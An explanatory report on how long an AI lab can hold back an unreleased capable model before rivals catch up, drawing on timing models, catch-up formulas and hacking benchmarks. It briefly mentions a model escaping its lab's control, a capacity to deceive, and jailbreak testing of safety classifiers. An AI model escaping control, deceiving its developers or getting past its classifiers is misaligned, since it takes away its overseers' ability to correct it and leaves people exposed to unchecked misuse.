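# Can an AI lab hold back a capable system while competitors catch up?

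## What it means to hold a capable system back

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It suspended any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

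A small number of companies, usually called frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs sell most of what they build, but sometimes a lab chooses not to release a system more capable than anything on the market, because it wants to make the system safer first or give other people time to prepare. A holding period, or hold, is the time during which a lab could release such a system but chooses not to. Competitors keep working towards the same capabilities during a hold, and it is unclear how long a lab can keep one going. By late 2026 this was a practical question. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside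 both companies were debating whether to release future models at all.

### From training to release

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it. This produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for passing tests. Along the way, the lab saves snapshots of the model and tests them.

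The system card (a lab's published account of a model and its testing) for Claude Mythos Preview says that Anthropic examined several versions of the model, including a "helpful only" one with no safeguards. Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to check for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and loss of human control. Early signs during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before opening an early version to staff in general, on 24 February 2026. Tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, and Anthropic decided to give it to a small number of partners for defensive work instead of putting it on general sale.

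Anthropic's staff were thus using Mythos Preview before a final version existed. A model isn't finished on any single day, so a hold has no exact start. It begins roughly when the lab has a version it could release.

A capable model can sit unreleased for months, and usually does. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, note that every model behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini first spent months inside its lab for safety testing, capability testing and refinement. They call this a good thing, but some of the motives they list have little to do with safety. For example, a lab has an obvious reason to keep a system that speeds up programming and research from its competitors. They also suggest that the delay could serve the public as an "adaptation buffer". Security firms, for instance, could use the strongest models to find and patch flaws before attackers can use comparable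 ones.

### Four situations

Axios's report on Astra used "slow", "delay" and "pause" within a few lines. These words cover several measures, which have different effects on rivals and on risk.

| Situation | Training of more capable systems | Use by the lab's own staff | Use by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops | Existing systems, as before | Existing systems, as before |
| System nobody uses | May go on | None | None |
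| Internal use | May go on | Yes | None |
| Restricted access | May go on | Usually | Selected organisations |

A pause stops the training of more capable systems, whereas a hold keeps back one that already exists. A lab can do either without the other. OpenAI did some of both in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run stayed paused for longer, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI said it had "slowed the pace of scaling", which is closer to pacing, meaning slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

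The strictest way to hold back a system is to store its weights and let no one run them, including the lab's own researchers. This is probably also the rarest way. Labs often still use models that appear to be shelved. Meta delayed the release of Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, more than once in 2025, but it had already used Behemoth to train two smaller models, as TechRepublic noted in *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*.

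Internal use, which much of the literature calls "internal deployment", means running a system inside the lab, for research or coding for example, without outside users. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe a system that performs tasks and generates value only within the organisation that created it. Such a system often runs with fewer safeguards than customers get, and it may read the company's code, change some of it and start training runs, which no customer can do. California law draws a similar line. The act archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation. The act covers internal use separately, and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks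 from that use. By this definition, a lab that runs a system only for its own staff is still holding it back, although critics doubt this.

Restricted access means deploying a system only to selected outside organisations. Mythos Preview's partners received it through a programme called Project Glasswing, so the hold ended for them but continued for everyone else. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay sceptical of holds that allow development and internal use to continue, suggests that an arrangement like this probably misses most of the benefits of a public release, including broad public awareness of what the systems can do.

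### Two hard cases

In June 2026 Anthropic launched two products built on the same underlying model. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and released Claude Mythos 5, which lacks Fable's safeguards in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests that touch on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities). Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answers those requests instead, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

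A lab can release a model while holding back some of its capabilities. Anthropic released the model for general programming and office work but restricted access to its hacking capabilities. This restriction is only as effective as the classifiers that enforce it. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past the safeguards) in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during brief initial testing.

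The other hard case is a model that is late because it is not good enough to sell. Meta planned to ship a model code-named Avocado in mid-March 2026, then postponed it until May at the earliest, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*. In internal tests, Avocado trailed the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in reasoning, programming and writing. It beat Google's Gemini 2.5 but could not match Gemini 3.0. Meta could presumably have released it anyway, but the delay does not count as holding back a capable system, because rivals already sold something better. Nobody needed time to prepare for Avocado, and no competitor could undermine the delay by catching up. Meta released the model on 8 April under the name Muse Spark, and it came fourth on a composite index of AI capabilities, with 52 points to the leaders' 57, according to The Next Web's *Meta's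 Muse Spark is here* (2026).

Behemoth is a less clear case. Meta claimed that it beat leading models of the day on several science and mathematics benchmarks, but some employees questioned whether it improved enough on its predecessors to justify a release. A cautious delay and a commercial one look the same to the public, which mostly has to rely on the lab's explanation.

### Two races

Avocado's delay set Meta back in the race to sell products, but whether a lab can keep holding a system back depends on the race to match that system's capability. A lab can fall behind in sales while staying ahead in capability. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) suggest that labs may come to prefer this, because a system that automates AI research speeds up its owner's work and can widen the leading lab's lead. That lab may then cut back its outside releases for competitive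 gain while it races on internally.

Holding a system back may even slow competitors. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that once a model is public, other developers can use it in their own research or distil it, which shrinks the leader's advantage.

If a competitor sells a weaker product during a hold, the lab loses customers, but the dangerous capability stays off the market and the lab can continue the work it wanted time for. The hold loses its purpose if a competitor reaches the same capability and releases it without safeguards, even if that competitor earns nothing from it. Sales help pay for the computing power that keeps a lab ahead, so by reducing sales, a long hold could also shrink the lab's lead in capability.

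### When a hold is stable

A hold is stable if it lasts as long as its purpose requires, the lab keeps control of the system throughout, and no overriding reason arises to end the hold early. A two-year hold, for example, is too short if the work it is meant to allow time for takes three years. The lab loses control if somebody copies the weights or the system itself escapes. An overriding reason might be a rival about to release an equally dangerous system with weaker safeguards, or a shortage of money that threatens the lab's survival.

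*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the time requirement for a pause in development. It measures danger by the hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A useful pause has to begin before the hazard exceeds an agreed ceiling, last until safety research has made it possible to resume development below that ceiling, and finish within the lead. In the paper's example, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of research, but the lead allows only 12. Within the class of policies the paper studies, a pause of intermediate length is never strictly better than the better of two options, not pausing or pausing for the whole lead. The figures depend on the example's assumptions, and a hold stops release rather than training, but a hold also requires comparing the time the work needs with the time rivals need to catch up.

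A developer's "lead" can mean two things. The raw lead is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped advancing, which can be much longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, assumes a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. The difference comes from diffusion, the progress a follower makes by using the leader's ideas and results. In the model's baseline, diffusion initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. It closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows.

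On these numbers, a lab that holds back a system and also pauses training could expect about a year before the follower catches up. If the lab keeps training better systems and the follower stays six months behind, the follower will match the held system in only six months.

### The argument that holds must fail

The case against stable holds rests on six premises.

1. The work for which a lab holds a system takes longer than the lab's lead over its rivals.
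2. Knowledge of how the lab built the system leaks to those rivals.
3. Thieves can steal the model weights.
4. Investors and staff can force the lab to release the system.
5. Holding does not pay if rivals do not hold.
6. The lab can change its promise to hold.

The conclusion is that no hold lasts as long as its purpose requires.

Each premise describes a way a hold can fail, so anyone defending a particular hold needs an answer to all six. These failures can also make one another worse. Leaked knowledge shortens the lead, and rivals' behaviour gives a lab a reason to rewrite its promises. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of models whose capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, Axios reported, on the ground that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards.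 By July, the leading American developers were close to agreeing that progress might soon require a slowdown and that it was not viable for any lab to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Some staff would push for a longer hold. Many of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit before safety, and some people inside the labs wanted training of new models to stop altogether.

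The argument also has a gap, because its premises are only that theft, forced release and broken promises can happen, while its conclusion requires that one of them happen before the hold has served its purpose. The likelihood of that depends heavily on how long the hold lasts. If, purely for illustration, a hold had a 2% risk each month of ending through theft, the total risk would be about 11% over six months and about 52% over 36 months.

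## How much time a hold has to buy

How long a hold has to last depends on its purpose. Software companies may be able to fix a list of known flaws within a few months. Learning to control a system more intelligent than its makers could take years, and nobody knows how many.

Waiting also does harm. If a system could help cure diseases, some of the people it might have saved will die during the hold. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs that harm against the gain in safety and calculates the best delay.

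### The price of waiting

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He writes about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what people can) and superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability. He does not specify where one ends and the other begins.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average without it. He supposes that superintelligence could lead to medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch would kill everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence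 gave people an average of only 60 more years, the threshold would be 33%.

A lab considering a hold has to decide when to launch. In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety work cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at a rate of 2.5% a year. The best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

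Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work halves it every year. The formula then gives a delay of 2.6 years, which brings the risk down to 3.4%. If safety work removes 90% of the risk each year, the delay is only 1.3 years. If it removes only 5% a year, the formula gives no delay at all, because the extra safety doesn't make up for the deaths that occur during the wait. The delay is long only when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. For example, a 50% risk that shrinks by 10% a year justifies waiting more than nine years.

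Bostrom then adds a preference for benefits that come sooner, a better quality of life after launch, and an aversion to gambling with one's life. These move the best launch date in different directions, but the delays mostly stay under ten years.

### Two phases

The basic model assumes that safety work always proceeds at the same speed. Bostrom drops this assumption and divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 runs from today until AGI is technically ready to deploy. Phase 2 is any further time its developers choose to wait before deploying it at scale. Bostrom calls Phase 2 a pause, but it is a hold because it delays release.

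In phase 1, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once the real system exists, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for the ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid progress for weeks to months (phase 2a), then fast progress for about a year (2b). He expects progress to return to roughly its phase 1 speed for several years (2c) because researchers will have solved the easier problems. After that, only slow, fundamental research remains (2d).

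The basic formula helps explain why this pattern favours a short hold. At a risk of 20%, further waiting is worthwhile if safety work is cutting the risk by more than about 9% a year, but at a risk of 2% the threshold rises to about 70% a year. Safety work would have to speed up to justify a long hold, but Bostrom expects it to slow down. In his full model the best hold is often "months or a small number of years". He mentions weeks only as a possible length for phase 2a.

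Bostrom assumed this pattern of progress without measuring it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives it some support in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he says, offer almost endless insight into what can go wrong. His company sells such models, so he has an interest in this view, but it is hard to see how anyone could test for a capacity to deceive in a system that lacks it.

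A lab will not know at the start how dangerous its system is. In another version of the model, Bostrom treats seven levels of initial risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by a fifth, and its chance of failing each test equals its remaining risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The lab typically launches within a year or two unless the system started out very risky. A lab that follows this policy cannot know in advance how long its hold will last, which makes it harder to plan around a rival's progress.

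Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can also shorten phase 1, it is often best to hurry through it to reach the productive start of phase 2 sooner. In one of his cases, a world on course for AGI in five years would do best to launch after only 1.3 years. This advice is dangerous for a lab that cannot count on being able to hold its system back, because the lab would give up safety progress in phase 1 and might then have to release before making the faster progress of phase 2.

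### When a delay does more harm than good

Bostrom lists many ways a delay, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a delay comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Development may move to less scrupulous companies or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime, so AI leaps ahead when the delay ends. People also stay exposed for longer to dangers that a more advanced system could have reduced, and a temporary stop may become a permanent ban.

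Most of these dangers come with government bans and international agreements. Bostrom finds a hold by a single leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no regulator and ends on its own once a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is a few months. That could cover phase 2a, but probably not the year or so of phase 2b.

### Whose interests count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations. Häggström cares about them, and leaving them out means accepting risks of extinction that he would not. He also doubts that living people want what Bostrom's model assumes. He expects most would never accept a 95% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and would find even a 1% chance absurd. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority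 of the world's population before launching superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

On an online forum, other critics argued that Bostrom neglects outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, and gives too little weight to other ways of extending life. One of them changed the basic model to assume that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example of a 20% risk that halves every year, this assumption lengthens the delay from 2.6 years to about 8.3 and cuts the risk at launch from 3.4% to about 0.06%.

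Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible position, which makes its consequences worth working out. He had explored the opposite perspective in earlier papers. He answered the point that people care about their children's future by saying that they also care about their parents, who have less time to wait. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify longer delays.

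These replies defend the exercise, but they do not make its results a guide to policy, and the paper says it supports no particular policy. The demand for consent would still apply even if Bostrom had the best date exactly right. Nearly all these objections favour a longer delay, which is what matters most to a lab planning a hold. Anyone who gives weight to future generations should treat "months or a small number of years" as closer to a minimum.

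### How fast safety research reduces the danger

Bostrom tries out many speeds of safety progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* settles on one. In its model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the hazard:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

State hazard comes from running a model at a level of capability already reached. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model, which may behave in ways its developers do not expect. Each extra unit of S multiplies the hazard by 1/e, or about 0.37. When a lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety, S grows by about 0.086 a month, or 1.03 a year. A year of ordinary safety research therefore multiplies the hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

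At this rate the hazard halves in about eight months and falls to a tenth in about 27 months. Giving safety a larger share of computing power shortens these times less than proportionally, because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Quadrupling that share to 20% makes learning 1.5 times as fast, so cutting the hazard to a tenth still takes about 18 months.

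These numbers are scenario inputs, not estimates. The monthly figure is worked backwards from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that strict safety rules would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The model assumes that a 12-month pause would achieve the same cut, and the 0.36 largely follows from that. The model also keeps the rate of learning constant, so if Bostrom is right that the easy problems are solved first, the later reductions will take longer than in the model.

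The 0.36 is also a comparison of hazards at the same capability and speed of development. In a pause, step hazard disappears and state hazard falls as knowledge grows. But a lab that holds back one system while training a stronger one still faces step hazard, and state hazard rises with capability. Its total hazard could therefore rise during the hold even as its safety research succeeds.

The paper also simulates two rival countries that pause together. The probability of catastrophe is 80% if both race, 27% after a 12-month pause, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. A fourth year lowers it only to 1.5%. These results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for example through a defensive intervention. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause leaves the probability at 79%, because the second country still continues its own development. Similarly, a lab's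 safety work during a hold does little to reduce the danger from a rival's system, unless the rival adopts that work or the lab's own system can protect against the rival's.

### The durations people ask for

Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If the hazard falls at the rate in *Agreements Have a Clock*, two years would cut it to about 13% of its starting level.

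Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wants a much longer delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI (make it reliably pursue what people intend). His group's plan, *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence until 2040. The disagreement is partly about how far to reduce the risk. A large reduction takes less time than reaching high confidence, and at the same illustrative rate, cutting the hazard to 1% of its starting level would take about four and a half years.

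Amodei has also proposed a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a lab may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would restrict internal use, not release. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate of about four months on the AI Futures Project's model. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All of these estimated delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants.

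A pause can also delay dangerous capabilities by much less time than the pause lasts. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 to deal with safety and security concerns. Lifland's modelling suggests that this delay of about six weeks, with other research continuing, pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

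Defensive work on software probably needs less time. Once developers know about a flaw, fixing it and getting the fix to users may take weeks or months rather than years. But a model that finds many flaws at once could overwhelm the people who have to fix them, and some users never update.

The time society needs to adapt is harder to estimate. Amodei wants more time for public deliberation, but a hold may not provide it. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a large gap between public and internal models makes it more likely that AI will outpace society's ability to understand it and react. People cannot prepare well for abilities they have never seen, so a lab that holds back a system to give society time would at least have to tell people what the system can do.

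| Purpose of the delay | Time needed | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fix known software flaws | Perhaps weeks to months | Rough assumption |
| Make the fastest safety gains on a finished system | Weeks to months, then about a year of fast progress | Assumption by Bostrom |
| Greatly reduce the risk of serious failure | An extra year or two | Judgement by Amodei |
| Cut the hazard to a tenth | 18 to 27 months | Scenario inputs in *Agreements Have a Clock* |
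| Make the risk from superintelligence very small | Many years | Judgement by Lifland |

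## How quickly rivals reach the held capability

A lab that wants a year or two for safety work can have it only if no rival reaches the same capability sooner. How soon a rival gets there depends on how far behind it is and on where its progress comes from, since a rival that mostly learns from the leader slows down when the leader stops.

### The catch-up formula

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds the same amount of capability, a, every month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap every month, so it adds δG when the gap is G. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after

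T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months, where G is the gap on the day the leader stops. The ratio δG/a compares the two sources of progress on that day.

A follower that keeps pace with a moving leader advances at a speed of a + δG, so the raw lead is G/(a + δG) months. Catching up after the leader stops takes longer, because diffusion fades as the gap closes. The two times are equal only if there is no diffusion.

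The paper's raw lead of six months and catch-up time of 12 months come from the AI Futures Project. For the catch-up time to be twice the raw lead, δG/a has to be about 3.9, which means diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the moment the leader stops. If the gap is 100 points, the follower initially gains about 17 points a month, about 13 from diffusion and three to four from its own research. It closes 69 points in the first six months and the remaining 31 in the next six.

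The 80% is inferred from two assumed numbers, not measured. With the same catch-up time of 12 months, a raw lead of four months would imply a diffusion share of 94%, and a lead of eight months would imply 58%. Observers of Chinese AI also disagree about how much it depends on American work. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) favors a simpler explanation for Z.ai, one of the strongest of those developers, which is that the company has long experience and is very good at its work. The committee's explanation would be better news for a lab planning a hold, because the lab can take steps to limit diffusion but can't change how skilled a rival is.

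### What secrecy could add

The formula also gives the time a lab could gain by keeping its knowledge to itself. The cases below, which the paper does not tabulate, come from changing δ in its equations on the day the hold begins and leaving the follower's own research unchanged.

| Diffusion during the hold | Time to match the held system if the lab stops developing | Time to match it if the lab keeps developing at full speed |
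|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 months | 6 months |
| Halved | About 16 months | About 9 months |
| None | About 29 months | About 29 months |

The lower rows overstate the catch-up time because they keep the follower's own speed constant. In the paper's fuller model, the follower's computing power grows and better models speed up its research. Halving diffusion then gives a catch-up time of 14.9 months instead of 16, and the difference would be much larger over a period as long as 29 months. Small improvements in secrecy add little time; in the example, cutting diffusion by a tenth adds about 0.6 months.

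The right-hand column applies to a lab that trains its next system during the hold, so the follower reaches the held system after only the raw lead. Halving diffusion adds less than three months in this case, because the widening gap leaves the follower more to learn.

These figures rest on the assumption that knowledge spreads as easily from an unreleased system as from a released one. Holding a system back may give the lab some extra time, because rivals cannot train their own models on the system's outputs.

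### A leader that slows down

The leader can also slow its development without stopping it. If it advances at a steady speed v, the gap moves towards (v − a)/δ, where a is the speed of the follower's own research. If v is less than a, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader finishes first; otherwise it never does. In the example, the follower's own research supplies about a fifth of its progress, so the leader could slow to about a fifth of its former speed and still stay in front.

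In the fuller model, the leader can slow down even more. It can stay ahead while devoting as little as 0.86% of its computing power to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed, because research has diminishing returns and the follower's own research is slow. If the leader devotes only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

A lab that slows down gives its rivals less catching up to do, even if it stays in front. If the leader in the simple example halves its speed, the gap shrinks towards 37% of its original size and the catch-up time falls from 12 months towards about seven. A lab that slows down for a long time and then stops will therefore have much less time before rivals catch up than a lab that stops at once, counting from when each one stops.

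All of this concerns a follower that depends heavily on the leader. The paper also covers a rival that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and relies entirely on its own research. This rival catches up in 4.4 months rather than six because it has more computing power than the leader had when it made the same progress. How quickly a lab's nearest competitor catches up therefore depends as much on who that competitor is as on the size of the gap.

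### How far behind the open models are

Most measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. If an open-weight model matches the held system, it undermines the hold more than a closed model would, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw it.

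Ihle (2026) compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI capability. For each benchmark, he set a series of target scores and counted how many months after the first closed model the first open model reached each one. In May 2026, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train on public questions or very similar ones, so the private figure is probably more accurate, but it may be somewhat too high because a few closed developers have had some access to supposedly private tests.

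The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a method from educational testing to estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI had fixed its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look weak.

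In July, CAISI (2026) assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a model from June. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports comparable results. The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks, which takes much longer planning. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the main simulated network.

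A much smaller gap appears on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. There yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 trailed by 3.4 months and DeepSeek V4 Pro by only 2.2. The estimates for these two models differ by a factor of two or more, depending on the test:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
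| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Benchmarks the developer reported | About 2 months | No estimate |
| Short hacking tasks (UK) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Combined measure (US government) | About 8 months | About 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (UK) | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |

The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) found that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. The method is lenient, as *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* explains. Each score has a margin of error, and an open model counts as having caught up if there is at least a 5% chance that it is the better one. If the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months. On hacking alone, the newest figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from 16 October 2026,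 is six to seven months. A spring study by Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder (2026), found a lag of 5.7 months across 291 hacking tasks.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. The UK institute measured a gap in hacking capabilities of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, so that gap seems to have narrowed. Over roughly the same period, Epoch AI's figure for general capabilities rose slightly, from three months to four.

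News reports often express the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June, and by October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3%. A small difference in scores can represent many months of work. The average gap on Epoch AI's index is eight points, about 5% of the 147 points that OpenAI's o3 scored in April 2025. But according to Epoch AI, the leading models have been gaining 14 points a year, so eight points is about seven months of progress.

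On the more demanding tests, the best open models are about 4 to 8 months behind. If catching up takes twice the raw lead, as in the formula's example, a leader that stopped all development could stay ahead of them for 8 to 16 months. If the leader kept developing, the open models would match the held system in 4 to 8 months. The longer of these periods would cover the year or so when Bostrom expects safety work on a finished system to go fastest, but none would cover the two years at the upper end of what Amodei asks for.

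### The gap among the leading labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are much closer to one another than the open models are to them. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, OpenAI held the record from December 2024 with o1. Google DeepMind took it on 31 March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI took it back 16 days later with o3. The margins of error for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 overlap, so it isn't certain that o3 was better.

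Release dates show that none of these labs could rely on a long lead over the other two, but not which lab had the capability first, since each may have tested its model internally for months. The leading labs also do a great deal of their own research and have vast computing power, so the favourable ratio in the catch-up formula probably doesn't apply to them. If one of them stopped, having fewer ideas to copy would not slow the others much. If a lab leads by one or two months, its rivals may catch up in one or two months.

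### How long it took to match Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, which provides a rare chance to measure how long rivals take to match a particular held system. The UK institute had tested the model on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", and it was the first to complete the attack. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

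OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to reach this level. *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* (Willison, 2026) noted on 30 April 2026 that the institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about three weeks earlier, and that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. OpenAI's match came about nine weeks after 24 February, when Anthropic's own staff got access to an early version of Mythos Preview.

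OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement in only three weeks, so it must already have been far along in developing the model. The Decoder reported that the UK institute regards hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A rival can therefore reach a held capability without aiming for it or knowing that another lab has it, so even complete secrecy at Anthropic would not have prevented this match.

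Mythos Preview also improved while under restricted access. In UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), a newer version finished the simulation "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before. So OpenAI had caught up with the system Anthropic announced, but perhaps not with the one Anthropic had by May.

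Open-weight developers took longer. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The release caused a stir, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (programming what users see on a website). *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that it came third overall on the Artificial Analysis index, level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

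Kimi K3's hacking results were much weaker. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts and got to step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. By the time of the assessment, four publicly released closed models had finished it, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI also gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It turned none of them into attacks that could take over the target, while the strongest models did so with about 20.

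An open-weight model thus repeated Mythos Preview's most publicised result a little over three months after the announcement, but not reliably. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. However, the simulated network has no defenders and sets off no alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

In August Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on the test of turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai initially planned to give access only to selected security partners, which suggests that followers sometimes restrict their models too. On Epoch AI's combined hacking index, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, in January or February, before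 Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. By mid-October, about six months after that announcement, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview on the index.

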